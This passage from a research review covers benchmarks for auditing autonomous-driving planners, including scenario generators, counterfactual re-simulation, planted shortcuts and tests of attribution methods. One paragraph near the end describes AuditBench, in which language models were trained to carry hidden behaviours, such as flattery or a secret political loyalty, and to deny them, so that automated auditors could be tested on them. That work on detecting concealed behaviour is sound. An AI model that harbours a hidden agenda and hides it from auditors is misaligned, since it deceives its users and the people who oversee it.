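A list of coordinates cannot test a system that works from camera images, so Kung, Yang and colleagues (2023) built *RiskBench*, a set of 6,916 scenarios in the CARLA driving simulator. They used it to compare algorithms that identify the object a driver has to respond to. It therefore tests whether an algorithm can judge which objects are relevant, but does not measure which objects a planner relies on.

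Each scenario starts as a script with a few settings, such as a four-way junction, an ego vehicle going straight on, and a car turning left across its path. By choosing the type and behaviour of the other agent, the designer also decides what the risk will be. Two people then act out the script in the simulator, one driving the ego vehicle and the other controlling the risk. Kung and colleagues used people because they wanted authentic interactions and because the situations they needed are rare in ordinary traffic. The scripts cover four types of scenario:

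- In interactive scenarios, the ego vehicle yields to another road user.
- In collision scenarios, there is a crash.
- In obstacle scenarios, something static is in the way, such as a construction zone.
- In non-interactive scenarios, there is nothing to respond to.

A program then replays the recorded movements and adds other road users as distractions, choosing their paths so that they do not interact with the ego vehicle. It can add light, medium or heavy traffic, and it changes the time of day and the weather. One performance by the two people can therefore yield many different-looking scenes with the same risk.

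The human experts drove without the added traffic, so removing it cannot change the recorded drive. In that sense, the added road users are irrelevant. It is less certain whether they should have affected a careful driver, for example when an added car approaches from a side street and then gives way.

One experiment by Kung and colleagues gives some support to the labels. They hid everything except the scripted risk from a planner trained on their own demonstrations. It collided in 0.4% of interactive scenarios and 5.3% of obstacle scenarios, compared with none when it could see everything, so the scripted risk was nearly all it needed to see to avoid a crash. The test would not detect an added car that merely justified driving a little slower.

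### Why did a 10-metre rule win?

Kung and colleagues compared ten algorithms on 1,689 test scenarios. A rule that flags everything within 10 m of the ego vehicle had the highest overall F1 score, 53.6 out of 100. The table gives precision and recall in percent, separated by a slash, for some of the methods. The false alarm rate comes from the scenarios with no risk.

| Method | Interactive | Collision | Obstacle | False alarms | Overall F1 |
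|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything within 10 m | 43.6 / 69.1 | 69.3 / 62.4 | 33.3 / 88.5 | 15.2% | 53.6 |
| RRL | 49.4 / 15.4 | 87.3 / 64.6 | 47.1 / 19.0 | 5.1% | 48.6 |
| DSA | 54.7 / 19.7 | 79.4 / 45.9 | 54.2 / 47.2 | 3.3% | 46.8 |
| QCNet | 40.0 / 56.6 | 60.3 / 45.4 | 38.2 / 68.9 | 14.5% | 46.4 |
| Everything within 5 m | 38.7 / 10.7 | 85.6 / 27.7 | 45.0 / 18.3 | 3.3% | 30.0 |
| Random choice | 9.5 / 50.0 | 19.2 / 49.8 | 7.2 / 50.3 | 80.8% | 15.1 |

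RRL and DSA are trained networks that predict collisions from video, and RRL was even trained with the scripted risks as labels. QCNet predicts where each road user will go, and the algorithm flags those whose predicted path overlaps with the ego vehicle's.

Part of the explanation is that an object's distance is a strong clue to whether it is the risk in these scenarios. The random method flags about half of all objects, so its precision of 9.5% in interactive scenarios is roughly the share of objects that were the risk. Among objects within 10 m, the share was 43.6%. The script brings the risk close to the ego vehicle, whereas the program only has to keep other traffic out of the way, which is easiest to do by keeping it at a distance. A designer could add harmless road users at the same distances as the risks, for example in the next lane or behind a barrier, so that choosing objects by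 nearness alone would be no better than choosing at random.

Still, distance is a reasonable cue in real traffic too, and it is far from sufficient here. More than half of the objects that the 10-metre rule flagged in interactive scenarios were not the risk, and in obstacle scenarios two thirds were not. The threshold also matters a great deal, since the same rule with a 5-metre limit scored only 30.0. The result therefore points to weaknesses in the trained methods as well as in the scenarios. RRL and DSA learned to anticipate crashes, and both did much worse when the ego vehicle yielded or went around an obstacle.

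The ranking also depends on the measure. Kung and colleagues ran their planner again, showing it only the objects that each algorithm had flagged. In interactive scenarios, the planner collided in 6.2% of cases with the 10-metre rule, 1.2% with RRL and 0.8% with DSA. The two networks missed the risk in most frames, but they can detect it earlier from the images, which gives the planner time to slow down. An F1 score that counts every frame equally does not give early detection extra weight. In obstacle scenarios the 10-metre rule did better, with collisions in 26.4% of cases, compared with 38.5% for DSA and 54.3% for RRL.

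The scripts also allow only one risk per scenario. This simplifies scoring but rules out scenes with joint or indirect causes. It may also penalize algorithms unfairly, since the benchmark counts a false positive when an algorithm flags an added road user that comes near enough to deserve attention.

### Properties to vary independently

Distance is only one of several properties that can give away an agent's role. In SpurGen, class gives it away completely. A rule that calls every vehicle and pedestrian causal and everything else irrelevant would get all 1,781 roles right without looking at a single position or speed. An audit method would still need to find out which objects the planner responds to, but it would never have to work out that a particular car is harmless. All the irrelevant objects also stand still, so motion is nearly as informative. A generator should include cases that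 break each of these links:

| Property | Irrelevant agent | Causal agent |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Car 4 m away, behind a barrier | End of a traffic jam, 80 m ahead on a fast road |
| Class | Car driving away down a side street | Mailbox that has fallen into the lane |
| Motion | Pedestrian walking along the pavement | Broken-down car in the lane |

An agent's role cannot be completely independent of its other properties, because position and motion are what make most agents causal or irrelevant. A stationary car 10 m ahead in the ego vehicle's lane, for instance, cannot be irrelevant. But the designer can make sure that no single property determines the role, and can build pairs of scenes that differ as little as possible. For example, a pedestrian might be 20 m ahead and 3 m from the centre of the lane, walking at 1.5 m/s. If he is walking towards the lane, he will enter it in less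 than a second. If he is walking away, he can be ignored. The two scenes have the same position, class, speed and weather, and differ only in the pedestrian's direction and role. A planner that brakes equally in both is not using his direction.

SpurGen generates each scene in only one environment, and the amount of clutter changes with the weather. If a planner drives differently in the rainy scenes, the cause could be the rain, the different number of objects or the less confident detections. A comparison is easier to interpret if the same scene appears in sun, in rain and at night. The replay method of Kung and colleagues makes this possible, because the simulator can render the recorded movements again in different weather or lighting. But some changes of environment would also require different driving. A wet road lengthens the braking distance, so an expert recorded in dry weather may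 brake too late for the wet version of the scene.

*CausalVerse*, by Chen, Deng and colleagues (2025), shows how a designer can keep track of these links. It is designed to test whether a network can recover the variables behind an image, and five of its 24 rendered settings are traffic scenes. For each setting, the designers write down a causal graph, sample properties of the agents (such as a vehicle's position) and the environment (such as the weather) from that graph, and pass the values to a renderer. Users can change the graph. A designer who wants weather and clutter to be independent can check that no arrow connects them and that they have no common cause.

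Two distances, three classes (vehicle, pedestrian and roadside object), two motion states (moving or still), three environments and two roles already make 72 combinations. If SpurGen's 1,781 objects were spread evenly, each combination would have about 25. Some combinations, such as a moving tree, hardly exist, so class and motion will always be partly linked.

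## What is gained by re-running a scene without one agent?

A generator such as SpurGen assigns roles before the simulation starts, so a label can be wrong if the scene develops differently from the plan. Researchers can instead measure an agent's role by simulating the scene with and without that agent, from the same start, and measuring how far the ego agent's path shifts. In the SpurGen example, this would show whether the slow car still matters once another car has cut in ahead of it. It also gives the size of each agent's effect, which a role assigned in advance does not.

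Nobody can re-run a real street scene without one agent, because each scene happens only once. In *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) describe three steps for a related problem, predicting what a car's camera would have recorded if the car had driven differently: infer the state of the world from what happened, make the change, and work out what follows. The first step is hard with a recording, which does not show hidden cars or other drivers' intentions. A simulator already holds the complete state, including every agent's position, goal and rules, so only the last two steps remain.

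### A crowd of removable pedestrians

Rahimi and colleagues at EPFL built a dataset this way, but all its agents are pedestrians. They tested forecasting models, which predict where the ego pedestrian will walk, rather than planners, so the results apply to driving only by analogy.

The pedestrians follow a method called Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA). Each has a preferred velocity, straight towards its goal. For each neighbour, the program computes which velocities would soon lead to a collision and, assuming that the neighbour will do half of the avoiding, rules out all velocities on one side of a line. The pedestrian then takes the permitted velocity closest to its preferred one.

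Suppose a neighbour makes the ego agent move sideways at 0.15 m/s for four seconds, when it would otherwise have walked straight on. The ego agent's positions in the two runs differ by 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.60 m after each successive second. The effect is the mean of these differences, 0.375 m, which is well above the 0.1 m threshold for calling a neighbour causal. A neighbour has zero effect if its line rules out only velocities that the ego agent would not have chosen anyway, unless it changes another agent's path.

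Rahimi and colleagues limited each agent's view to nearby neighbours within a 210° field, so a pedestrian does not react to someone walking behind them. They also made some agents follow others, so the followers are either non-causal or indirect causes. The simulator records which agents were recently visible, which allows a wider range of influences. A causal neighbour counts as indirect only if it never comes into view.

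The average numbers of agents per scene were as follows:

| Scenes | All agents | Non-causal | Direct causal | Indirect causal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open area (20,000 for training, 2,000 for testing) | 13.03 | 1.31 | 8.35 | 0.48 |
| Narrow street (2,000 for testing) | 21.39 | 6.13 | 9.92 | 1.47 |
| Dense crowd (2,000 for testing) | 29.98 | 9.47 | 12.27 | 2.55 |

The three categories do not add up to the total because neighbours with effects between 0.02 and 0.1 have no label. If the total includes the ego agent, an open-area scene has about 1.9 unlabelled neighbours, more than its 1.3 non-causal ones. Only about one neighbour in nine is non-causal in these scenes. A benchmark for spurious reliance would need many more non-causal agents, as in the dense crowd.

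### Do forecasting models respond to the right neighbours?

To score a model, Rahimi and colleagues delete each neighbour from its input in turn and compare the shift in its forecast with the true effect. They call the result the average causal error:

ACE = (1/K) · Σ_i | Ê_i − E_i |

K is the number of neighbours, E_i is the true effect of neighbour i, and Ê_i is the shift in the forecast. For planners, E_i is relevance and Ê_i is reliance. In the earlier mailbox example, removing the pedestrian shifted the expert's path by 9.4 m and the planner's by 1.9 m, an error of 7.5 m. Removing the mailbox did not shift the expert's path but shifted the planner's by 5.6 m, an error of 5.6 m. The average causal error is about 6.6 m, which includes both the planner's weak response to the pedestrian and its spurious reliance on the mailbox.

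The measure compares only the sizes of the shifts. If a pedestrian makes the expert move half a metre to the left and the model half a metre to the right, the error is zero.

Rahimi and colleagues tested five published models on the open-area scenes. Each model receives eight time steps and forecasts the next twelve. The forecast error is the average distance from the true path, and all values are presumably in metres:

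| Model | Forecast error | ACE, non-causal | ACE, direct | ACE, indirect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-LSTM | 0.329 | 0.027 | 0.532 | 0.614 |
| S-LSTM | 0.314 | 0.031 | 0.463 | 0.523 |
| Trajectron++ | 0.312 | 0.024 | 0.479 | 0.568 |
| STGCNN | 0.307 | 0.049 | 0.330 | 0.354 |
| AutoBots | 0.255 | 0.045 | 0.595 | 0.616 |

They conclude that recent models are already partly robust to the removal of non-causal agents, and that the models' main weakness is underestimating the effects of causal agents, especially indirect ones.

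The low errors on non-causal agents are weaker evidence than they look, because the true effect of such an agent is below 0.02 by definition. All five models have average errors above 0.02 in that column, so a model that ignored every neighbour would beat them. STGCNN's forecast must move by between 0.03 and 0.07 on average when a non-causal neighbour is removed.

A shift of a few centimetres rarely matters in practice, so Rahimi and colleagues have some reason to call the models robust. But a low average error can include rare, large mistakes. If a model ignored 39 harmless neighbours and moved its forecast by a metre for the fortieth, its average error would be 0.025 metres, roughly the same as Trajectron++'s. For research on shortcuts, it would be more useful to know how often a harmless agent causes a large shift. Rahimi and colleagues also did not plant a shortcut for the models to learn,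 so the low errors are little evidence of how a planner would behave after training in a town where mailboxes stand beside crossings.

The evidence for underestimation is better. It comes from a separate analysis of AutoBots by Rahimi and colleagues, because an error of 0.5 in the table could mean that the model responded too much or too little. They used neighbours spread evenly across the range of true effects and fitted a line to the model's estimated effects. For a perfect model, the line would have a slope of 1. AutoBots underestimated the effects, severely so for indirect causes. This is direct evidence for only one of the five models.

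Indirect causes may be harder partly because the training scenes contain only about 9,600 of them, compared with 167,000 direct ones. They may also be less useful for forecasting. If the neighbour in between has already started to change course during the eight observed steps, the model can forecast the ego agent's path from that neighbour alone.

The table also shows that accurate forecasts do not guarantee correct responses. AutoBots had the lowest forecast error but the highest errors on both direct and indirect causes. STGCNN did best on causal neighbours and worst on non-causal ones, as expected of a model that reacts more strongly to every agent.

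Rahimi and colleagues then used the measured effects to train AutoBots further. One method used only labels for whether each neighbour was causal. The other compared pairs of neighbours and penalised the model unless deleting the one with the larger true effect also caused the larger change in the model's internal representation of the scene. This ranking method reduced the causal error for both small and large effects and generally gave the best forecasts in denser crowds and narrow streets. Effect sizes therefore provide useful training information that causal labels alone do not.

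### Harmless one at a time, but not together

*CausalAgents* (2022) tests forecasting models on real recordings with human labels. Its main test deletes all the non-causal agents at once and assumes that the correct path stays the same. Rahimi and colleagues object that the labels describe individual agents while the test removes a group. In their own crowd scenes, the ego agent often changed its path when two or more individually non-causal neighbours disappeared. A model that also changed its forecast could therefore be right but be scored as less robust.

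This can happen under the ORCA rules. Suppose neighbour A forces the ego agent to step aside at 0.15 m/s, and neighbour B alone would force it to step aside at 0.145 m/s. Removing B changes nothing, and removing A lowers the sideways speed by only 0.005 m/s because B still forces the ego agent aside. The average shift over four seconds is then about 0.01 m, so both neighbours count as non-causal. But if both are removed, the ego agent walks straight on, and the average shift is 0.375 m.

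Small effects can also add up. If six neighbours each had an effect of 0.019, all in the same direction, their combined effect would be 0.114. A single agent with an effect that large would count as causal.

Removing one agent at a time can understate the risk posed by each pedestrian in a group. *Who Make Drivers Stop?* (2020) hides one object at a time from a trained driving model and uses the model's resulting confidence in "Go" as that object's risk score. When a group is crossing, each pedestrian's score is lower because the car would still have to stop for the others.

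Adding agents one at a time to an empty road solves some of these cases, as the blocked junction showed, but using both removal and addition can still miss a cause. For example, the ego vehicle may have to slow down because there is a slow car ahead in its lane and two slow cars, one behind the other, in the only other lane. Removing either car from the other lane changes nothing, because the remaining one still makes a lane change pointless. Adding either one alone to an empty road also has no effect. A researcher has to remove both to see that they matter.

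Each additional neighbour doubles the number of scenes needed to check every group. With 10 neighbours, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 scenes, including the original, compared with 11 when the researcher removes only one neighbour at a time. Lusvarghi and colleagues report that Autoware takes about 160 ms to calculate one trajectory. At that speed, for 10,000 scenes with 10 neighbours each, one machine would take about five hours for single removals and about 19 days for all groups, not counting the time to re-simulate the traffic. Removing every pair as well as every single neighbour takes 56 runs per scene and would solve the three-car example.

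### The second run must differ only by the missing agent

The method assumes that two runs of an unchanged scene are identical. This holds for Rahimi and colleagues' simulator, but driving simulators often use game engines, which are designed for speed over exact repetition. The length of a physics step may depend on how long the previous image took to draw, and parallel calculations may finish in a different order each run.

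In *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (2021), Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues repeated identical scenarios in CARLA and found that positions deviated from the average by up to 59 cm. The deviation stayed within 1 cm only when they kept the computer's load at or below 75% and ended each run at the first vehicle collision. Even then, two runs could differ by 2 cm, which is as large as Rahimi and colleagues' limit for a non-causal agent. Newer set-ups may vary less than this one from 2021. A designer can measure the variation by repeating each unchanged scene several times, then set the limit above it.

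Random behaviour creates another problem, because deleting a car can change the traffic even if that car affected nobody. Suppose a simulator draws each car's reaction time from one fixed sequence of random numbers. If the researcher deletes the second car, the third car receives the second car's number, the fourth receives the third's, and so on. Giving each agent its own sequence avoids this. Researchers can also average over many random runs, but this measures the agent's average effect in scenes of that kind, which may differ from its effect in one particular scene.

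*CaFe* (2026) uses paired runs with shared random seeds to find a less obvious fault. In some simulators, a user can instruct one vehicle to cut in ahead of another, and the other vehicles may react to the instruction before the cut-in is visible. The test replays the instructed vehicle's exact movements with and without the instruction, so any difference in the other vehicles' behaviour must come from the instruction itself. In a simulator with this fault, removing the vehicle would also remove the instruction's effect on the others, so the measured effect would reflect information that a driver on the road could not have had.

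### From pedestrians to vehicles

Several recent projects apply parts of the method to road traffic. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to a full re-run. In its system, AXIS, a language model queries a two-dimensional driving simulator to explain why a vehicle behaved as it did. A REMOVE query deletes a vehicle from the start of the simulation. The remaining vehicles plan their own actions, so the removal can affect the ego vehicle indirectly. The ten scenarios contain at most five vehicles, so 16 runs per scenario would cover every combination of the ego vehicle's neighbours. Gyevnár and colleagues use the runs as evidence for explanations and do not produce a labelled benchmark.

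Other projects hold more of the scene fixed:

| Work | What changes | Do other agents react? | What the comparison measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahimi and colleagues | One pedestrian removed | Yes | Effect on a simulated pedestrian |
| Gyevnár and colleagues | One vehicle removed | Yes | Evidence for an explanation |
| Lusvarghi and colleagues | One vehicle added to an empty road | No | Effect on Autoware's plan |
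| Lusvarghi and Gozalvez | One object removed from a single frame | No | PlanT 2.0's reliance |
| Zhang and colleagues | The ego vehicle's own path | No | Change in the camera view |

Zhang and colleagues argue that fixed behaviour is reasonable for about a second after the change, because human drivers need roughly that long to react. A benchmark that measures braking over four or five seconds needs traffic that responds to the change.

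Fixed paths can also make an added car behave oddly. Lusvarghi and colleagues first simulate the full traffic for ten seconds, then give Autoware one car at a time, along with that car's future path. A car that slowed for another vehicle in the full simulation still slows when that vehicle is absent, so its measured effect partly reflects the missing vehicle.

They also trained a small model to predict the effects without re-running Autoware. It takes 0.9 ms per object, but its typical error is 0.5 m. The model is accurate enough to distinguish a car with an effect of 6 m from a harmless one, but not to identify small effects.

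A simulation can also start from a recording. In *Simulation-Based Counterfactual Causal Discovery on Real World Driver Behaviour*, Howard and Kunze (2023) took 3,396 scenes from a real driving dataset, extracted the moments when drivers chose a new speed, and simulated alternative decisions. Their approach was better at identifying which driver influenced another than methods that only analyse the recorded movements. But the simulation needs an assumed model of how drivers make decisions, and an incorrect model could produce an incorrect causal link.

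Fully synthetic scenes also depend on assumed rules. When Rahimi and colleagues used ORCA to forecast real pedestrians, its average error was 1.28 m, compared with 0.51 m for AutoBots. The measured effects are exact for ORCA's pedestrians, but real people may respond to different neighbours. Training on these effects did improve forecasts of real pedestrians, so the rules are still useful.

The designer of a driving benchmark could re-run the expert that taught the planner. PlanT 2.0 learned from PDM-lite, a rule-based driver in CARLA that checks for future collisions and sets its speed by the distance and relative speed of the object ahead. Re-running PDM-lite without each agent in turn would give each agent's true effect on the expert. Comparing those effects with PlanT 2.0's reliance on each agent would show which of the planner's responses the expert does not share. The labels would still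 reflect PDM-lite's rules. A careful human may brake earlier and more gently when a truck is following closely, but PDM-lite's rule for following the object ahead does not depend on the truck.

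## How do researchers obtain a planner whose shortcuts are known?

To score an audit method, a researcher has to know each agent's role in the scene and which irrelevant agents the planner relies on. If a method flags a mailbox as influencing a planner that nobody has examined, the researcher knows that the mailbox is irrelevant but not whether the planner responds to it. Researchers therefore test audit methods on planners with planted shortcuts. They either write the planner by hand, with the shortcut as one of its rules, or train a network on data that contains a misleading correlation.

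### SpurGen's mock planner

Guo and colleagues wrote a mock planner by hand for their SpurGen scenes. It reads the list of objects in a scene and applies these rules:

| Object | Sunny | Rain | Night | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle in the path, soon to be hit | brakes | brakes | brakes | proper |
| Vehicle cutting in | brakes | brakes with extra caution | brakes | proper |
| Pedestrian in the path | brakes | brakes | brakes with extra caution | proper |
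| Tree | ignores | ignores | ignores | proper |
| Mailbox | brakes | brakes | brakes | global shortcut |
| Billboard | brakes | ignores | ignores | local shortcut |

The extra caution in rain and at night makes the test harder. Without it, any response that changed with the environment would be a shortcut, and a method could find the billboard shortcut by looking for such changes. The mailbox shortcut also makes the test harder, because it works in every environment and comparing environments will not reveal it.

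Under the rules, the answer key counts all 204 mailboxes as spurious reliance but counts billboards only in sunny scenes. Sunny scenes make up 134 of the 400, so about 57 of the 171 billboards should count, for a total of about 261. Guo and colleagues report 255, which leaves 51 billboards if every mailbox counts. The difference from the expected 57 is within the range of chance, and the total averaged about 265 over five random versions of the benchmark. The planner's measured reliance also fits. It averaged 0.25 over all billboards, so if the planner ignored all but 51 of them, its average reliance on those 51 was 0.84, the same as for mailboxes.

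But a rule in the code does not always affect the plan. Suppose the rules prescribe braking at 4 m/s² for a car ahead and 2 m/s² for a mailbox. If the planner adds the two, deleting the mailbox reduces the braking from 6 to 4 m/s². If it uses only the larger value, deleting the mailbox changes nothing, and a method that reports no reliance on the mailbox in this scene is correct. Guo and colleagues describe their rules in words and give no formula for combining them. The strength of the mailbox rule also varies from one mailbox to the next, and they list weak reliance as one reason their method misses some cases. Their answer key therefore seems to include mailboxes that barely affect the plan. Because the planner runs almost instantly, a designer could measure the effect of every deletion and publish the results as a second key.

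Guo and colleagues also built versions of the planner with weaker and stronger shortcuts, and a "causal-heavy" version that presumably gives more weight to real hazards. The table shows how much the plans changed, on a normalised scale, when the researchers added one irrelevant object or deleted every object they had rated as irrelevant using a geometric score. The last column gives the share of cases in which the plan changed in the right direction after a change to a real hazard, such as the car ahead braking.

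| Planner | One irrelevant object added | Irrelevant objects deleted | Correct response to a hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak reliance | 0.09 | 0.09 | 69% |
| Default | 0.18 | 0.20 | 69% |
| Strong reliance | 0.21 | 0.33 | 66% |
| Causal-heavy | 0.14 | 0.21 | 63% |

Strengthening the shortcut affected the deletion test more than the addition test, probably because a planner already braking for one mailbox has less room to react to another. All four versions failed to respond correctly to about a third of the changed hazards (last column), which shows that even a hand-written planner can have unintended faults. In some of these scenes, the planner may already have been braking as hard as its rules allow.

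### The previous action as a planted cue

Researchers who plant a shortcut through training data usually follow the experiments of de Haan and colleagues, who used five simulated control tasks: MountainCar (a weak car has to rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a one-legged robot), and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task, they trained an expert by reinforcement learning, recorded it, and trained two clones with the same network design on the same recordings.

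One clone also received the expert's previous action, as an extra number in the input in MountainCar and Hopper and as a small digit drawn on the screen in the Atari games. The other clone received random noise instead of the extra number, or the Atari screen without the digit. The previous action does not influence the expert's next action, but it predicts it well because experts often repeat an action for several steps. In MountainCar, the previous action carried 0.654 bits of information about the current action, while the two inputs the expert used carried 0.707 and 0.377 bits.

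All the clones reached almost zero error on recordings they had not seen, but those that saw the previous action did worse when they had to act for themselves. As the number of recordings grew, the other clones approached the expert's score. Those that saw the previous action either needed many more recordings to match the others or never did. In Pong, the clone that saw the digit predicted the expert better than the other clone but scored fewer points.

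De Haan and colleagues give these results as curves, but they also reproduce numbers from a driving experiment by Dequan Wang and colleagues in the video game Grand Theft Auto V. A planner that received the ego vehicle's past positions predicted the recorded driving better than one without them (a perplexity of 0.834 against 0.989, where lower is better). But when it controlled the car, it drove about half as far, needed 2.9 interventions against 1.3, and had 6.5 collisions against 3.4. This is weaker evidence about shortcuts, because the researchers did not plant one and past positions contain a lot of information besides the previous action. The number of collisions also varied widely.

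To confirm that the extra input was at fault, de Haan and colleagues trained a network with a random selection of its inputs switched off at each step. They then ran it with different selections and fitted a weight to each input based on whether scores were higher with it on or off. In MountainCar and Hopper, this search switched off the previous action, kept the true causes, and recovered most of the lost performance within tens of trials. In Pong, it discarded the part of the image code that represented the digit and kept the parts for the ball and paddles.

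The recordings alone could not have shown which inputs the expert used. In MountainCar, the current state follows from the previous state and action, so once those are known, none of the three inputs adds more than 0.03 bits of information. Researchers using a standard statistical test would conclude that the expert used none of them.

### Later results are less uniform

*Object-Aware Regularization for Addressing Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2021) repeated the experiment on 27 Atari games, with the previous action drawn on the screen as a digit. The average score of plain clones fell from 82.0% to 73.2% of the human level, but in nine games they did no worse with the digit than without it. Two of the nine were Enduro and UpNDown, where de Haan and colleagues had found a drop in score. The new experiment used a different expert and showed the clones one frame at a time instead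 of two, so the damage seems to depend on such details. We also can't tell from the scores whether the clones in those nine games ignored the digit or relied on it without harm.

The same work found that clones can learn shortcuts from unaltered recordings. Clones trained on ordinary Pong images played badly whether or not the score was visible, while clones trained with the score covered played well in both conditions. Researchers who use a network trained without the planted cue as a control therefore can't assume it is free of shortcuts.

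A network that receives several past frames can work out the previous action from them, so researchers don't need to draw it on the screen. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) studied this more natural version of the shortcut, in which a clone repeats what it was doing. Torne, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction*, found that this repetition depends on the type of network. They trained a small predictor to guess each action from the one before, and divided its error on expert recordings by its error on a clone's own behaviour. A ratio above 1 means that the clone's actions are easier to predict from the previous action than the expert's are. In three simulated robot tasks, networks that output an action directly had ratios above 1, so they overused past actions. Diffusion networks start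 from random noise and refine it into an action. Their ratios were far below 1, so they underused past actions even though they too had access to the history.

In driving, *AutoFocus-IL* (2025) plants a cue of this kind in CARLA. It chooses icons according to the expert's action and draws them along the top edge of each camera image, without changing the traffic or the recorded driving. Training covers ten routes with 20 expert drives each. The icons are easy to add and certainly irrelevant, but they are not agents. A planner that learns the icons might not learn the mailbox, because the icons always appear in the same strip of the image, while a mailbox appears at different distances and angles, sometimes behind a parked car.

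### Did the network learn the cue?

A network may not rely on a planted cue if something else predicts the answer just as well. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2021) gives an example from image classification. Earlier researchers had given every dog one kind of background and every bird another, and assumed that a network trained on these images must rely on the background. Zhou and colleagues trained such a network and found that it was highly accurate with either the background or the animal alone. They raise a similar objection to *Benchmarking Attribution Methods with Relative Feature Importance* (Yang, 2019), which scores explanation methods on networks whose reliance on objects and backgrounds is supposed to be known. A network trained to name the background may ignore the object in front of it, even if the two always occur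 together.

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested directly whether each network relied on a planted cue. They trained networks to estimate age from hand X-rays, with a hospital tag pasted onto the X-rays of all children who had not reached puberty. They then added the tag to X-rays that the network had placed in other age groups and counted how often its answer changed to "pre-puberty". If more than 85% changed, they treated the network as reliant on the tag. For a network to count as normal, the rate had to stay below 10% for every age group and for all three cues, which were the tag, a striped pattern and a blurred background.

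The same check would work for a planner. Suppose a planner trained in the town with mailboxes at its crossings brakes in 4 of 200 scenes of clear, empty road. The researcher adds a mailbox to the other 196 scenes, and the planner brakes in 172 of them, a score of 0.88. Two comparisons would show whether the mailbox itself is responsible. If a litter bin of the same size in the same place triggers braking almost as often, the planner is responding to any object by the kerb. A second planner, trained on the same streets with the mailboxes placed at random, should rarely brake for either object.

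Adding a cue can reveal reliance that deleting it misses. Zhou and colleagues point out that a network can base its answer on the absence of a cue. For example, a planner might not slow down at a crossing because there is no mailbox on the kerb. There is no mailbox to delete in that scene, so the researcher has to add one to reveal the reliance.

Another check is to change the cue's strength. *Towards Robust and Adaptive Motion Forecasting* (2021) gave forecasting models an extra input that rose with the curvature of a pedestrian's path. When this input was stronger than in training, two standard models forecast that the pedestrian would abruptly slow down, although the observed movement was the same.

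### Making the cue necessary

Zhou and colleagues went further and built data on which a network could not do well without using the cue. Each image had one of two labels, which they kept with probability r and otherwise switched to the other. They then added a watermark or another alteration that depended on the resulting label. A network that ignores the alteration has an expected accuracy of at most the larger of r and 1 − r. With r = 0.7, the limit is 70%. On 200 test images, such a network would reach 80% by luck only about once in a thousand attempts, so a higher accuracy is very strong evidence that the network uses the alteration. With r = 0.5, the original image does not help predict the resulting label.

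In a driving simulator, a designer could make the expert brake in randomly chosen scenes and put a mailbox in exactly those scenes. A planner would then need the mailbox to predict the braking, but only if no other input reveals it. Once the expert starts to brake, the ego vehicle's falling speed reveals it, so a planner could predict most of the braking without the mailbox. To prevent this, the designer would have to withhold the vehicle's speed and recent motion, or score only the moment before braking begins. An expert that often brakes for no reason in the traffic also teaches the planner less about proper braking.

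Both groups used their networks to test methods that are supposed to show which parts of an input a network uses. Zhou and colleagues trained 100 image classifiers with r = 0.5. Seventy of them exceeded 95% accuracy, which they could only do by relying almost exclusively on the alteration. A correct method would therefore have assigned nearly all of the importance to the altered region. The best method, SHAP, assigned it 69% on average when the region covered 40% of the image. In a similar test with beer reviews, the choice between "a" and "the" was the only clue to the label. These words received 8.6% of the total attention weight, only slightly more than their 7.9% share of the text. Zhou and colleagues recommend testing such methods on networks with planted cues before applying them to real networks.

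Adebayo and colleagues found that several methods could detect a visible cue when the researcher knew what to look for. When the researcher did not, none was reliable, and some methods highlighted the hospital tag even in networks that did not use it. They also asked 200 people to judge networks that classify dog breeds. Without a hint about the cue, participants did not clearly reject the faulty networks with any of the methods. With a hint, they clearly rejected them with only one method, which measures reliance on concepts that the user names in advance. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, compared explanations from networks with and without a planted cue and concluded that some methods may detect unknown cues. An auditor of a driving planner usually has to look for unknown cues, because nobody has said which roadside objects to suspect.

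Researchers now plant hidden behaviours in language models for the same purpose. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) trained 56 models to each show one of 14 behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty, and then trained them all not to confess it. Some models learned from conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, and others from documents that described it, an approach inspired by Marks and colleagues (2025). They tested every model in 50 scenarios and confirmed that it showed its behaviour more often than the original model did. An automated investigator with its best tool identified the behaviour in more than 80% of its attempts on the document-trained models, but the tool helped much less with the others. A method's score can therefore depend on how the behaviour was planted, so scores on a driving benchmark that plants every shortcut in one way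 may not hold for shortcuts planted differently.

### A certain answer or a realistic network

With the mock planner, researchers can be certain whether a flagged object is a false alarm. None of its rules involve trees, so a method that flags a tree is wrong. In a trained planner, the tree might be a shortcut that nobody planted, like the score display in Pong. Researchers can then use the list of planted shortcuts to count how many of them a method finds, but not how many of its other flags are mistakes. To count those mistakes, they have to remove each flagged object and check whether the plan changes.

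But the mock planner leaves out much of what makes an audit hard. It receives mailboxes as separate, labelled items and reacts to each by a fixed rule, so deleting one removes exactly one influence. A trained network that works from images may respond to a mailbox together with the kerb and the shadow beside it. De Haan and colleagues saw a mild form of this problem when they mixed MountainCar's three inputs so that the previous action no longer had its own input. Their search for the true causes then ended with a score of −145 instead of −137. SpurGen's four planners also share one design, so they differ in the strength of their shortcuts but not in how they work.

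The mock planner is therefore most useful for ruling methods out. A method that cannot find a mailbox rule in a few lines of code is unlikely to work on a network, but success on the mock planner is only weak evidence that a method would work on a real one. Stronger evidence has to come from trained planners, ideally several that learned the same shortcut in different ways and passed a direct test such as the one by Adebayo and colleagues.

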